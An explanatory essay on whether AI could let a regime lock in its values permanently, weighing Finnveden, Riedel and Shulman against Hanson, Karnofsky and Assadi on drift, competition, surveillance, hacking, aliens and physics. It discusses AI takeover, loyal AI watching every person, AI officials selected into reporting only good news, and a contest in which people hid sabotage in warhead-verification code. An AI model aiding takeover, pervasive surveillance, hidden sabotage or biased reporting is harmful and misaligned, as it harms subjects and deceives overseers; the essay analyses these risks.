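Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption solid. They are "somewhat less certain" that AI systems could be given the right goals and would keep them. They know of no specific credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent.

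They also think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the danger from alien civilisations. They consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

Even 20% seems high for such a long period. If the risk of drift were constant, a regime would have an even chance of avoiding it for a trillion years only if the annual risk were about 7 in 10 trillion. Individual minds could drift far more often than this, provided that others noticed and reset them. This safeguard is convincing when only a few copies drift, but much less so when every copy accepts the same bad argument and regards the result as progress, since there may be nobody left who would think of resetting them. A regime that only wanted to last a million years could reduce this danger by learning very little, while one that had to leave Earth and survive beyond the solar system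 would have much more to learn.

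## Why does Robin Hanson doubt that lock-in would be permanent?

Robin Hanson's main objection to lock-in is that a regime could lose to a rival even if the values of its minds never changed. He expects a society that devotes many resources to staying the same to fall behind societies that don't. He also doubts that immortal minds would keep their values, or that a single power will take over the world. But he doesn't rule out permanent tyranny. He worries about a government that rules the whole civilisation, and about a regime so easy to defend that it could ignore its rivals.

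### Immortality and decay

Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that immortality doesn't guarantee that an AGI would take over the world or keep the goals it was given. He was replying to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, which argued that AGI could make values last because an AGI need never die, since its software can be copied exactly and moved to new machines. If a group built its goals into an AGI and used it to take over the world, MacAskill wrote, those goals might guide civilisation for as long as civilisation lasted.

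A world of ageless AI systems could be as divided as the world of bacteria. Until recently, Hanson notes, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal. Yet bacteria compete constantly, and no strain has driven out all the others.

Firms, clubs, cities and nations can also outlive their members indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Harvard's founders wanted it to train Puritan ministers. It has survived for nearly four centuries, but few of its students now plan to become ministers.

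Hanson adds that software "consistently rots" because programmers keep altering it to suit new machines and new users, not because it physically wears out. Each alteration tends to make the next one harder, until starting again takes less work. He expects something similar to happen to emulated minds. Such a mind could live forever, but he thinks its career would end when younger and more flexible workers replaced it.

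Error correction doesn't solve this problem. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose keeping copies of an institution's values in different places. These copies would protect the original version of the values, but not the version that engineers had been adapting for ten thousand years.

However, software rots mostly because the world around it changes. IBM's current mainframes can still run many programs from the 1960s because it has kept the old instructions working. A regime that controlled all its own hardware could do the same. Decay is therefore a serious danger for a regime that has to keep adapting, but much less so if it can keep its surroundings unchanged.

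### Why Hanson expects values to drift

By 2018 Hanson was comparing the history of human values to a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, without limit. If values took one step each century, they would typically be ten times as far from where they began after a hundred centuries as after one.

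Drifting values might also never return to where they started. Someone who steps at random along a line will eventually return to the start, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance of ever returning is only about 34%, and values can vary in far more than three ways.

More recently, Hanson has argued in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that we have broken cultural evolution, the process that used to correct bad changes in societies. He describes it as humanity's special strength. For most of history there were thousands of small cultures. Famine, disease and war destroyed many of those whose customs worked badly, and people copied the neighbours who did well. Much of the world now shares a single culture, a historical anomaly that The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) lists among his themes. Because there are few cultures to compare and little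 danger of starvation or conquest, a harmful custom can spread everywhere before anything stops it.

Hanson's main example is the worldwide fall in fertility. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, describes cultural drift as the underlying cause. If the trend continues, he expects insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace the shared culture.

MacAskill thinks that if the world agreed on its values, there would be much less pressure on them to change. Hanson thinks they would keep changing, often for the worse, because no successful rival would show people what they were getting wrong. Recent history supports Hanson's view, since attitudes to marriage, religion and children have shifted quickly even as countries have become more alike. But his evidence comes from societies that let each generation make up its own mind. A regime seeking lock-in would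 not allow that, and it could use loyal machines to hold attitudes in place, which none of those societies tried to do.

Hanson seems to accept that a civilisation could stop the drift if it gave up enough. According to a summary posted with *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a conversation between him and the researcher Katja Grace, he worries that preventing drift would mean not colonising other stars for a billion years. AI would make the choice more urgent by speeding up change, even if AI systems shared their builders' values.

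### Will one power take over?

Even if a power could keep its values, it would have to defeat everyone else before it could impose them. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument relies on an intelligence explosion, which Hanson calls "foom", to explain how this would happen. MacAskill wrote that a slower takeover was also possible, perhaps by many AI systems, but in Hanson's view he never showed how a slower takeover would lead to permanent rule.

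Hanson explains his doubts about foom in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If AI needed one great discovery, the team that made it could get far ahead of everyone else. If it needs thousands of small improvements, rival teams will each find some of them and can copy or buy the rest.

Hanson's evidence suggests that large jumps in innovation are uncommon. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a modest share of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they are useful. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was an unusually big step, but Hanson thought it was no bigger than some earlier steps in computing.

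In the same interview, Hanson guessed that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks far too long, but progress has come from several rival companies, as one would expect from his argument about small improvements.

Smooth progress can still produce a huge lead if it is fast enough. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Hanson's examples are good evidence against a single decisive discovery, but they don't rule out this kind of lead, which would depend on how quickly the second project could copy the first.

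### What would it cost to freeze a society?

Hanson had already criticised Karnofsky's digital dictatorship in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021). He argued that a rebellion succeeds when enough people with military power coordinate, so a totalitarian government tries to stop people from finding out who else is discontented. It controls the schools and the news, plants spies among the population, and watches its own officials even more closely. All this takes a lot of resources, which rival societies can use for other things.

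Hanson didn't expect new technology to help such governments much. Rebels could get past listening software by speaking indirectly. Ems could probably do the same even if the government could read the surface of their minds. Governments can already kill unorganised opponents easily, so a remote "kill switch" in every citizen would add little. Enforcers might also be lazy, corrupt or rebellious.

This part of Hanson's case gets weaker as AI improves. He was writing about listening software below human level. Software that understands conversation as well as people do would catch many more hints, and loyal software wouldn't take bribes.

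His main objection was economic. In the future he describes in *The Age of Em*, ems build the computers, supply the power and write the code. Most have to work most of the time to pay for their own existence. In Karnofsky's scenario, the inhabitants can live out any story the ruler likes, which seems to ignore the work needed to keep the server running. Hanson compared this to a billionaire who pays people to live on an island and act out a fantasy instead of working. Billionaires could do this today, but he knew of none who wanted it enough to try.

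Resets would also make ems less productive, because an em restored from a copy several generations old would know how to work with equipment and organisations that no longer existed. A ruler could keep things unrelated to work the same, such as the colour of everyone's virtual wallpaper, with little loss of output, but not much that affected ems' work.

In the comments on the post, Karnofsky answered that a regime could lock in some important things without falling far behind its rivals. Modern states have differed enormously in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining broadly comparable in wealth and military strength. A regime might therefore lock in an official creed, or a rule about who outranks whom.

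Hanson replied that lock-in still required a civilisation-wide government or a large advantage for defenders, and that Karnofsky had to show why either was likely. He thought the discussion of ems and resets was irrelevant to this. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that if either condition held, lock-in would worry him much more in a society that could reset itself than in one with today's technology. He also called the full reset an extreme case, since a regime could reset people's minds while keeping the results of research.

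Karnofsky is right that digital technology affects the chance of lock-in. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something will shelter a society from competition, and that digital technology raises the chance of lock-in in a sheltered society from 5% to 60%. The overall chance of lock-in then rises from 1.5% to 18%. But if the chance of shelter is only 1%, the overall chance can't exceed 1% whatever the technology, so Hanson is right to ask for an argument that shelter is likely.

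How much the regime loses depends on whether its controls slow its growth. If guards and censors use up 10% of its output but don't affect growth, it will always be 90% as rich as an otherwise identical rival. If they also cut its annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the rival will be about three times as rich after 1,000 years and some 24,000 times as rich after 10,000, assuming growth can last that long. Censoring research would probably slow growth, though it would do less harm once there was little left to discover. Hanson agrees that technological change should nearly stop eventually, but he expects organisations and working relationships to keep changing.

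In his later essay on lock-in, Karnofsky added that lock-in may become more likely over time, because a society that rejects it can still choose it in any later century, while a society that locks itself in may never get another choice. This holds only if lock-in is hard to escape. If each free society has a 1% chance per century of locking itself in, and each locked-in society has a 1% chance of becoming free, about half will be locked in over the long run. If the chance of escape is only 0.01%, about 99% will be. The rivals Hanson describes would provide another way out by defeating locked-in societies.

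### Could a space settlement defend itself?

Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to end competition than to end ageing or disorder. He suggests three ways competition might still end. One power could get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and promise never to enter one another's territory. Or settlements could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. Defence would not have to be perfect, because rivals might leave a settlement alone if settling empty space took fewer resources.

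Hanson analysed fighting in space in "An Alien War Nightmare", a 2022 post reprinted in *Our Future*, a collection of his writing. He was thinking about civilisations from different planets, but most of his reasoning also applies to human colonies.

Hanson expects distance to help the defender. An attacker firing a beam at a target many light years away has to predict where the target will be when the beam arrives, so a careful defender would keep anything valuable moving unpredictably. The side with more resources nearby would then win most battles, and bringing more from far away would be slow. A tiny probe might travel at half the speed of light, land, and build a civilisation from local materials, but an army can't grow on the way to a battle. Hanson guesses that moving large forces faster than about 2% of the speed of light might use too many resources to be practical.

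Distance protects a civilisation much less against a patient attacker. A power could tax its interior for millions of years and pile up weapons at the border until its neighbour had no hope of winning. It might then advance with little fighting, because the weaker side would flee or surrender. Hanson calls this a nightmare partly because fear of it could make every civilisation waste most of its resources on border defences. Where three powers met, two could join forces against the third.

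An army moving at only 2% of the speed of light could travel 20,000 light years in a million years, about a fifth of the way across the Milky Way. So a regime that planned to last a million years could not rely on being light years from its enemies, as Karnofsky's remote server does. It would need to be stronger than any force that could arrive in that time, or at least strong enough to make an attack not worthwhile.

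An attacker might also be willing to destroy a settlement rather than capture it. A one-kilogram object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about three megatons of TNT, and a planet can't dodge it. So a settlement that could repel any invasion might still give in to a threat of destruction. A digital regime could scatter its computers among many small moving habitats, but then it would have to keep control of them all.

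There is no agreement on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. A commenter on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave defenders roughly an 80% chance of having it in most respects, but showed no calculation. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Nautilus, used evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejected Torres's picture of warring colonies as largely flawed. Assadi considers it unclear which side would have the advantage.

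Hanson's analysis suggests that a settlement would be fairly safe from a distant enemy of similar strength, but much less safe from a stronger neighbour. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. A regime would then be safe from every other group, though rivals in its own group could still threaten it.

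### Futures that nobody chooses

If competition continues, it may take the world in a direction that no one chose and almost no one would have picked. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future.

Farming is his main historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and ill more often than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land and so could support larger populations. When the two fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. People on remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, could carry on as before because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

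Modern governments seem to have more freedom than this. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, though Assadi thinks this makes their economies less competitive. He warns that such freedom may be temporary, because competition would have more time to eliminate inefficient ways of living if technological change slowed.

He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

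- A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
- Separate powers could coordinate well enough to restrain themselves.
- Defence could be so easy that a society could safely ignore its rivals.

If competition is sure to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as their all being absent. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, should put this at 12.5% or more. Getting below 1% would require being quite confident that each condition will be present, for example by giving each only a 20% chance of being absent, which makes 0.8%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, and he notes that the result should be lower if humanity may die out first.

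Coordination without a government does sometimes work. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each man moved along one place every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishermen enforced the system themselves.

States find this harder, because a deal can change their relative strength. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed resources. That country may then be strong enough to demand the rest. Karnofsky's plan to divide up the galaxy would face the same problem.

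Rivals might jointly build robots to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust the other's engineering. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to sabotage software for checking nuclear warheads without making it look suspicious. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Assadi concludes that nobody should be very confident that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

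Assadi's conditions closely match those under which Hanson and Karnofsky think a lock-in could survive. A world government that could stop ruinous competition could also protect a dictator from rivals, and a secure border would protect a cruel community just as well as a peaceful one. So the less likely an evolutionary future is, the more opportunity someone has to lock in a regime, though people with that power might never use it.

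### The race for empty stars

Strong defences might not end the competition, however. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a race to settle space in which colonists never conquer each other. They send out small spacecraft, which Hanson calls seeds, and whoever lands first at an empty star keeps it. The model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend stars, but the race to land first still decides who settles the universe.

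Suppose each journey covers ten light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. A colony that grows for 30 years before launching its own seeds will advance ten light years every 50 years, or at 20% of the speed of light. A colony that waits only 20 years will advance at 25%. If their descendants behave in the same way, then after 10,000 years the first group will have travelled 2,000 light years and the second 2,500, so the people at the frontier will be descended from those who launched sooner.

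Leaving too early would be a mistake, because a young colony can launch only a few seeds. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* the average number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds *G* = *N*/*A* new ones on average. If *G* is 2, some colonists can leave sooner or fly further and still have enough descendants to continue. They pull ahead of the others, and their descendants can do the same, until *G* falls to 1. At the frontier, each colony therefore founds only one new colony on average, and its other seeds die on the way.

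Hanson compares this kind of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, because colonists use whatever helps them leave quickly and abandon the rest. Even those who fall behind mostly want to catch up, because their ancestors came from the frontier. He notes that he didn't consider in detail slower waves of colonists with different aims, or whether colonies might coordinate. A slower group could settle among the abandoned resources and build something lasting.

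Carlsmith describes a more extreme version of this problem in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?". He imagines "locusts" that want only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. Most rivals could copy a successful strategy while competing and return to their own goals afterwards (Assadi credits Shulman with an early version of this argument). But the locusts would burn an entire galaxy to make their next journey 1% faster, while anyone who had plans for the galaxy would not. Locusts also can't make a deal to slow down, because speed is what they want.

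Suppose locusts and another group leave Earth together, the locusts at 50.5% of the speed of light and the other group at 50%. The locusts will reach a star a million light years away nearly 20,000 years earlier. If the first to land keeps the star, the slower group gets nothing at that distance. If the groups start far apart, a 1% speed advantage matters much less, because each will reach the stars near its home first.

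Much therefore depends on what people agree on before colonists leave. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Once the fastest colonists have left, no slower ship can catch them to enforce a rule.

A regime that does not expand could survive all this. If defence is easy, it might keep its laws for a billion years while others settle the rest of the universe. This would be a permanent local lock-in, but it would affect very little of the future.

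### Would the result of competition be a lock-in?

Hanson doubts that a ruler's chosen values would last forever, but his account of competition allows that some values might, once the fittest ones have won.

On Ord's definition, this would be lock-in if no society could live differently without being displaced by competitors. Everyone might want to work less, but those who did would lose their place to those who didn't. On the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, the answer depends on whether the outcome was ever avoidable. If competition was always certain to lead to it, nothing became locked in. But if people could have prevented the race by coordinating, the outcome became locked in when they lost their last realistic chance to do so.

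The hardest-working and most aggressive kinds of people could remain dominant while governments and companies kept rising and falling, so the lock-in would not have to be institutional.

It is also unclear how bad the winning values would be. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, questions whether intense competition among AI systems would destroy all values. Humans are a product of evolution, and they care about friendship and music. A society that can't cooperate may lose to one that can, so some good traits might survive because they are useful. But this wouldn't protect anything that puts a society at a competitive disadvantage, which might include leisure or care for the weak.

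Competition doesn't always produce a stable winner, either. Among the side-blotched lizards of California, orange-throated males tend to outcompete blue-throated ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males outcompete orange ones. Each type becomes common in turn and then declines. Values might cycle in the same way. But even an endless cycle could count as lock-in if it could once have been avoided.

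Karnofsky therefore distinguishes three kinds of long-run future. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, competition leads to a largely predictable result, which is how he understands Hanson's picture of a world of ems who do little but work. In the third, which he calls "true dynamism", the future stays open and important events remain hard to predict. He suggests that people might have to take measures to prevent the first two outcomes and preserve some diversity and even randomness. Without a world government to enforce them, those measures would have to survive competition too.

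## What could bring down a regime that has no rivals?

Suppose a regime governs everyone, has far more wealth and weapons than anyone else, and has loyal AI systems to do its work. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this a dominant institution, and argue in their Forethought paper that it could probably keep its position until it met aliens or ran out of usable energy. Hanson expects lock-ins to end mainly because of rivals of similar strength, which this regime would not have. It would still have to deal with its subjects, natural disasters and perhaps distant colonies.

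### Loyal AI workers

A ruler whose soldiers stop obeying can fall within days, as the Tsar did in 1917. Workers can also bring down a ruler by striking. Strikes in the Iranian oil fields in late 1978 cut off most of the Shah's revenue, and he left the country in January 1979.

AI systems would command a dominant institution's army, gather its intelligence, generate its electricity and make its spare parts, so a general strike would achieve nothing. Its subjects could harm it only by attacking it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that such a regime could even kill everyone else and replace them with loyal AI systems, though they think stability would require far less. Assigning one AI system to watch each person would be enough, and they suspect that much less would do.

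The watchers could be quite bad at their job and still notice most long plots. A serious plot takes many steps, such as finding allies, testing their loyalty and getting weapons. If the watchers had only a 5% chance of noticing each step, a plot of 100 steps would have about a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed. This assumes that the risk at each step is independent, which would be false if plotters found a blind spot and used it repeatedly. But the regime could also fix any blind spot it discovered.

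Disloyal AI systems would be harder to watch than people, because a watcher might not understand what a more capable system was doing. The regime would therefore need to have the best AI, perhaps by banning anything better.

However, loyal workers would not settle quarrels among the people they obeyed. If a ruling council of twelve split evenly, the AI soldiers would need a rule for whose orders to follow, and a badly written one could put loyal soldiers on both sides of a civil war. The argument works best for an institution with a single clear goal or a single ruler.

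### What would it cost to watch everyone?

In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Together they perform between 10^15 and 10^16 calculations a second, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think is probably at least as many as a human brain performs. At that price, having a human-level AI watch one person constantly would have cost $87,600 a year. Watching all eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's annual output.

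By 2025 many companies were renting out Nvidia's newer H100 chip for $2 to $3 an hour, and about two and a half H100s do the work of eight A100s. The cost per person would then be roughly $6 an hour, or $55,000 a year. The total would still be about four times the world's annual output.

To bring the cost down to 1% of output, a regime could spend at most about $140 per person a year, which is also Bostrom's estimate for his recording tags. The price of computing would have to fall almost 400-fold. Finnveden and his co-authors report that it has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so this would take 10 to 33 years at constant output, and less if AI made the world much richer.

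A regime could also save money by not watching everyone closely all the time. Cheap software could record everyone and pass only the most suspicious moments to a human-level AI. If that AI spent just under four minutes a day on each person, the AI alone would already cost about 1% of the world's output, and it would need more than 50 million H100s running day and night.

The regime might not need to watch most of what people did. The three think it would have to control access to very destructive weapons and stop anyone from leaving to found an independent civilisation in space. It could stop worrying about people leaving once it had occupied every place worth going to. It might also have to suppress ideas, but only those that could corrupt its AI systems or lead to technology that threatened it. Otherwise its subjects could criticise it freely and even vote on most things.

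### Would the regime know what was going on?

Governments that watch everyone can still be badly informed. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) disputes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that machine learning could turn central control of information into an advantage for autocracies. When a figure affects officials' careers, they falsify it, and a program that learns from false figures will give false answers. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

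Citizens also distort the information a regime receives by keeping quiet. Farrell describes a study by Eddie Yang of 10 million posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive material. He found that self-censorship can severely weaken software meant to automate censorship, because people have stopped posting the things it needs to learn to recognise. In his simulations, adding more posts of the same kind hardly improved the software, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese government couldn't censor them, improved it a good deal.

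A world regime would have no uncensored Twitter to learn from. One commenter on Farrell's article recalled an old joke that after communism takes over the world, the Soviets will keep Finland capitalist so they know what things should cost.

Farrell doesn't discuss what would happen if the officials were AI systems too. They would have no careers or families to protect, so a loyal one would have no reason to report a false harvest. This answers much of the objection, but a regime could bring the problem back by accident. Suppose it regularly tests its AI officials for disloyalty and replaces those that fail, but some fail only because they reported bad news. After enough rounds, most of the remaining officials will report good news.

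AI officials would do less to solve the problem of self-censorship. AI monitoring in every home would pick up far more than people post online, but people who knew they were being watched might never say what they thought, even to their families. The regime could know everything its subjects did and still have little idea what they would do if its controls failed.

A regime might not need to know what its people think. Farrell's examples of governments that misjudged public anger are East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and Tunisia before the Arab Spring. In both countries the crowds won partly because the security forces did not keep fighting them, whereas loyal machines would have. Another commenter pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion. So although poor information is a strong reason to expect a dominant regime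 to govern badly, it is only weak evidence that the regime will fall. The exception is information about its own machinery, because a regime that wrongly believed its weapons were secure could lose them.

### One flaw everywhere

On attacks from within, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are mainly uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack that would cause only local trouble in a divided world might cause worldwide trouble in a centralised one. A hacker who takes over one country's police still faces the others if each country has its own police software, but if all the world's police are copies of one program, the same flaw could give the hacker control of all of them.

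In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious code, later known as NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread to companies around the world within hours and did about $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk lost almost all the servers that controlled access to its network. It recovered using a server in Ghana that had survived because a power cut disconnected it before the attack.

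A regime could do deliberately what Maersk did by luck and keep part of its forces offline, ready to retake control. But those forces would have to judge for themselves whether the rest had fallen to an enemy. If someone tricked them into believing it had, they might start a war against a government that was working normally. The regime could also use several kinds of AI, but it would then have to make sure every kind was loyal and they didn't fight one another.

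A flaw of this sort resembles the shared faults that can destroy every copy of a file, but those faults strike at random, while attackers search for flaws. That makes it almost impossible to put a yearly probability on the danger. The danger might shrink over time if the regime changed its software only to remove flaws, since eventually there could be few or none left. Any other improvements to the software would keep adding new flaws.

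Computer viruses that arise by accident seem much less dangerous. Diseases evolve because living things make mistakes when they copy their genes, and error correction could make copying mistakes in software extremely rare.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and the Sun

Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity's potential at about 1 in 10,000 this century. This covers both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If the risk were the same in every century, humanity would have a 37% chance of getting through a million years.

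A regime of machines should survive natural disasters much better than a human one. Natural pandemics wouldn't affect it. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, large asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they throw up enough dust to block sunlight for years, which kills crops and then the people and animals that depend on them. Machines don't need food, so they could keep running on nuclear power or a few years' supply of stored energy. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, and most of its worldwide damage came through the atmosphere. A much larger one could melt the planet's surface, but such impacts are far rarer, and the regime could probably deflect the asteroid. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

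If these advantages reduced Ord's figure by 99%, the regime's chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters would rise to 99%, though its human subjects might not survive them.

Machines are also vulnerable to solar storms in a way that people aren't. In March 1989 a solar storm cut off power in Quebec for about nine hours, and a much stronger one could damage electrical equipment across the world. Underground computers with their own generators would probably survive, but the regime would have to build them before such a storm hit.

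The Sun is a later threat. As it grows brighter, it will kill off all plants and animals on Earth within one or two billion years, and in seven or eight billion years it will probably swallow the planet. A regime that still had working spacecraft would have plenty of time to leave.

### Would distant colonies stay united?

To outlive the Sun, a regime would need to settle only a few nearby star systems, which could exchange messages within a few years and monitor one another. Communication and monitoring would be much harder for a regime that spanned the whole galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so someone who sent a question from one side to the other would wait 200,000 years for an answer. Communication between galaxies would be harder still, because they are usually about ten times as far apart as they are wide, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026).

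A regime's colonies would all begin with the same values, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that enough error correction could preserve these over any distance. If two colonies met again after a million years and had different ways of doing things, they could follow a procedure that both had carried from the beginning. Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that other astronomers find it contrived to suppose that aliens have all agreed to leave the Earth alone, because the galaxy is so large and light so slow that a single culture could hardly extend across it. Those astronomers had in mind civilisations that, unlike a regime's colonies, might have nothing in common at the start.

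Identical values would not keep the colonies united if the founder had wanted to rule the galaxy in person, because each copy of him would want to be the one who ruled.

Even colonies with the same impersonal goal could come to interpret it differently. Suppose the founding law reserves a tenth of every star's energy for prayer. One colony builds minds that pray a thousand times faster than humans, and another decides that prayer at that speed is meaningless. If they meet, both may agree to wake a stored copy of the founder and accept its ruling. But each would have to trust the other's account of what it had been doing, and a colony might not trust a neighbour that it thought had lost the true faith.

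The risk of rebellion also grows with the number of colonies. If a million colonies each have a one-in-a-trillion chance every year of abandoning the founding values, one of them will do so about every million years. A single rebel colony might fail, though. Neighbours 10 light years away would learn of the rebellion after 10 years, and their ships, travelling at half the speed of light, would arrive 20 years later. The rebels would have 30 years to prepare, but they might face half a dozen loyal colonies, each as large as their own. The regime would be in greater danger if many colonies independently reinterpreted the founding values in the same way.

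A regime could also lose its unity but keep its values. For example, the centre might be unable to control a colony on the far side of the galaxy, even though the same values still prevailed everywhere.

### When might it meet aliens?

A regime that dominated all of human civilisation could still meet a stronger one from elsewhere. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate when this might happen. They consider "grabby" aliens, who expand in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet one another. No civilisation like ours can begin inside a region they have taken.

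The first of the model's three unknowns is how strongly the chance of advanced life rises with time. The model assumes that life has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them in time *T* is then proportional to *T*^*n*, where *n* is the number of hard steps. The middle estimate of *n* is six, based on the timing of events in Earth's history. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

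Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear around them in the distant future, yet we are here only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. The paper proposes that we are early because grabby aliens will soon fill the universe. Any civilisation that arises in empty space must do so before then, which makes our date fairly typical. The paper uses that date to estimate the second unknown, how often grabby civilisations arise.

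The third is how fast they expand, which we can estimate from the fact that we don't see any. Aliens who set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light would take two billion years to reach us. Their light would take only one billion, so we could watch them coming for a billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, we could watch them for only about 110 million years. Slow aliens would probably be visible by now, so the paper concludes that grabby aliens must be fast.

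Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby aliens already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. One of their scenarios, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, gives a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years. A regime that lasted a million years would therefore be very unlikely to meet anyone. These figures assume that our descendants expand too, and a regime that stayed at home would wait longer.

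Tristan Cook extended the model in 2022 to cover a wider range of assumptions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude from this work that we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions that favour aliens. Cook's results depend heavily on how we should reason from the fact that we exist. If we should favour theories on which there are more observers like us, our descendants could almost certainly meet many grabby civilisations. If we should treat ourselves as a random sample of the observers who actually exist, there is about an 85% chance that they will never meet any. Hanson and colleagues implicitly reasoned in the second way but reached the opposite conclusion.

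*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions the hard steps, arguing that the evolution of beings like us was more predictable than the model implies. Kipping uses a simpler model without hard steps. In it, self-copying machines that travel at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had launched them. So they must be very rare, unless we live in one of the remaining gaps or have missed them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that a search for galaxies giving off huge amounts of waste heat found no obvious cases, but that machines could spread without producing so much. If aliens are hard to see, we can infer little about how fast they expand from the fact that we haven't seen them, and the estimated date of contact becomes much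 less certain.

Contact would not necessarily end the regime. If defence is easier than attack, it might keep everything it had occupied, which Hanson and colleagues estimate could be between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson imagined grabby civilisations joining a community in which each hears about and even meets thousands of others over the next 100 billion years. That could also endanger a regime, because its subjects could then see how others lived.

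Hanson objected to MacAskill's argument about lock-in on Overcoming Bias. Even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in about a billion years, he wrote, so "forever just isn't at issue here". If his model is right, he has a good case against lock-in lasting forever, but the eventual end of a cruel regime would be little comfort to people who lived under it during those billion years.

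### What physics allows

The expansion of the universe will eventually cut the regime off from any aliens outside its own group of galaxies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that this should happen in about 150 billion years, when nobody will be able to travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies.

The regime would then have to live on what it had. Economic growth would have ended long before. Cold Takes' *Key sources for the "most important century" series* cites analyses in which Hanson and Tom Murphy argue that growth at today's rate can't last more than a few thousand years. At 2% a year, the economy would grow about 10^86-fold in 10,000 years, but the Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms. The end of growth might trouble a government whose people expected to get richer every year, but it wouldn't matter much to one that depended only on loyal machines.

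Running out of usable energy would threaten any regime. New stars will stop forming in about a hundred trillion years, and although the regime could store fuel and use it slowly, it couldn't make more. It couldn't switch everything off to save energy, because stored information decays unless something repairs it, and repairs use energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, and a computer that corrects an error has to erase the record of what went wrong.

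The minimum energy needed for a repair is lower at lower temperatures. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that living things might last forever on a limited supply of energy by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled. But in 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, physicists expect space will never get colder than about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. The energy needed for each repair could then never fall below a certain amount, so a limited supply would be enough for only a limited number of repairs.

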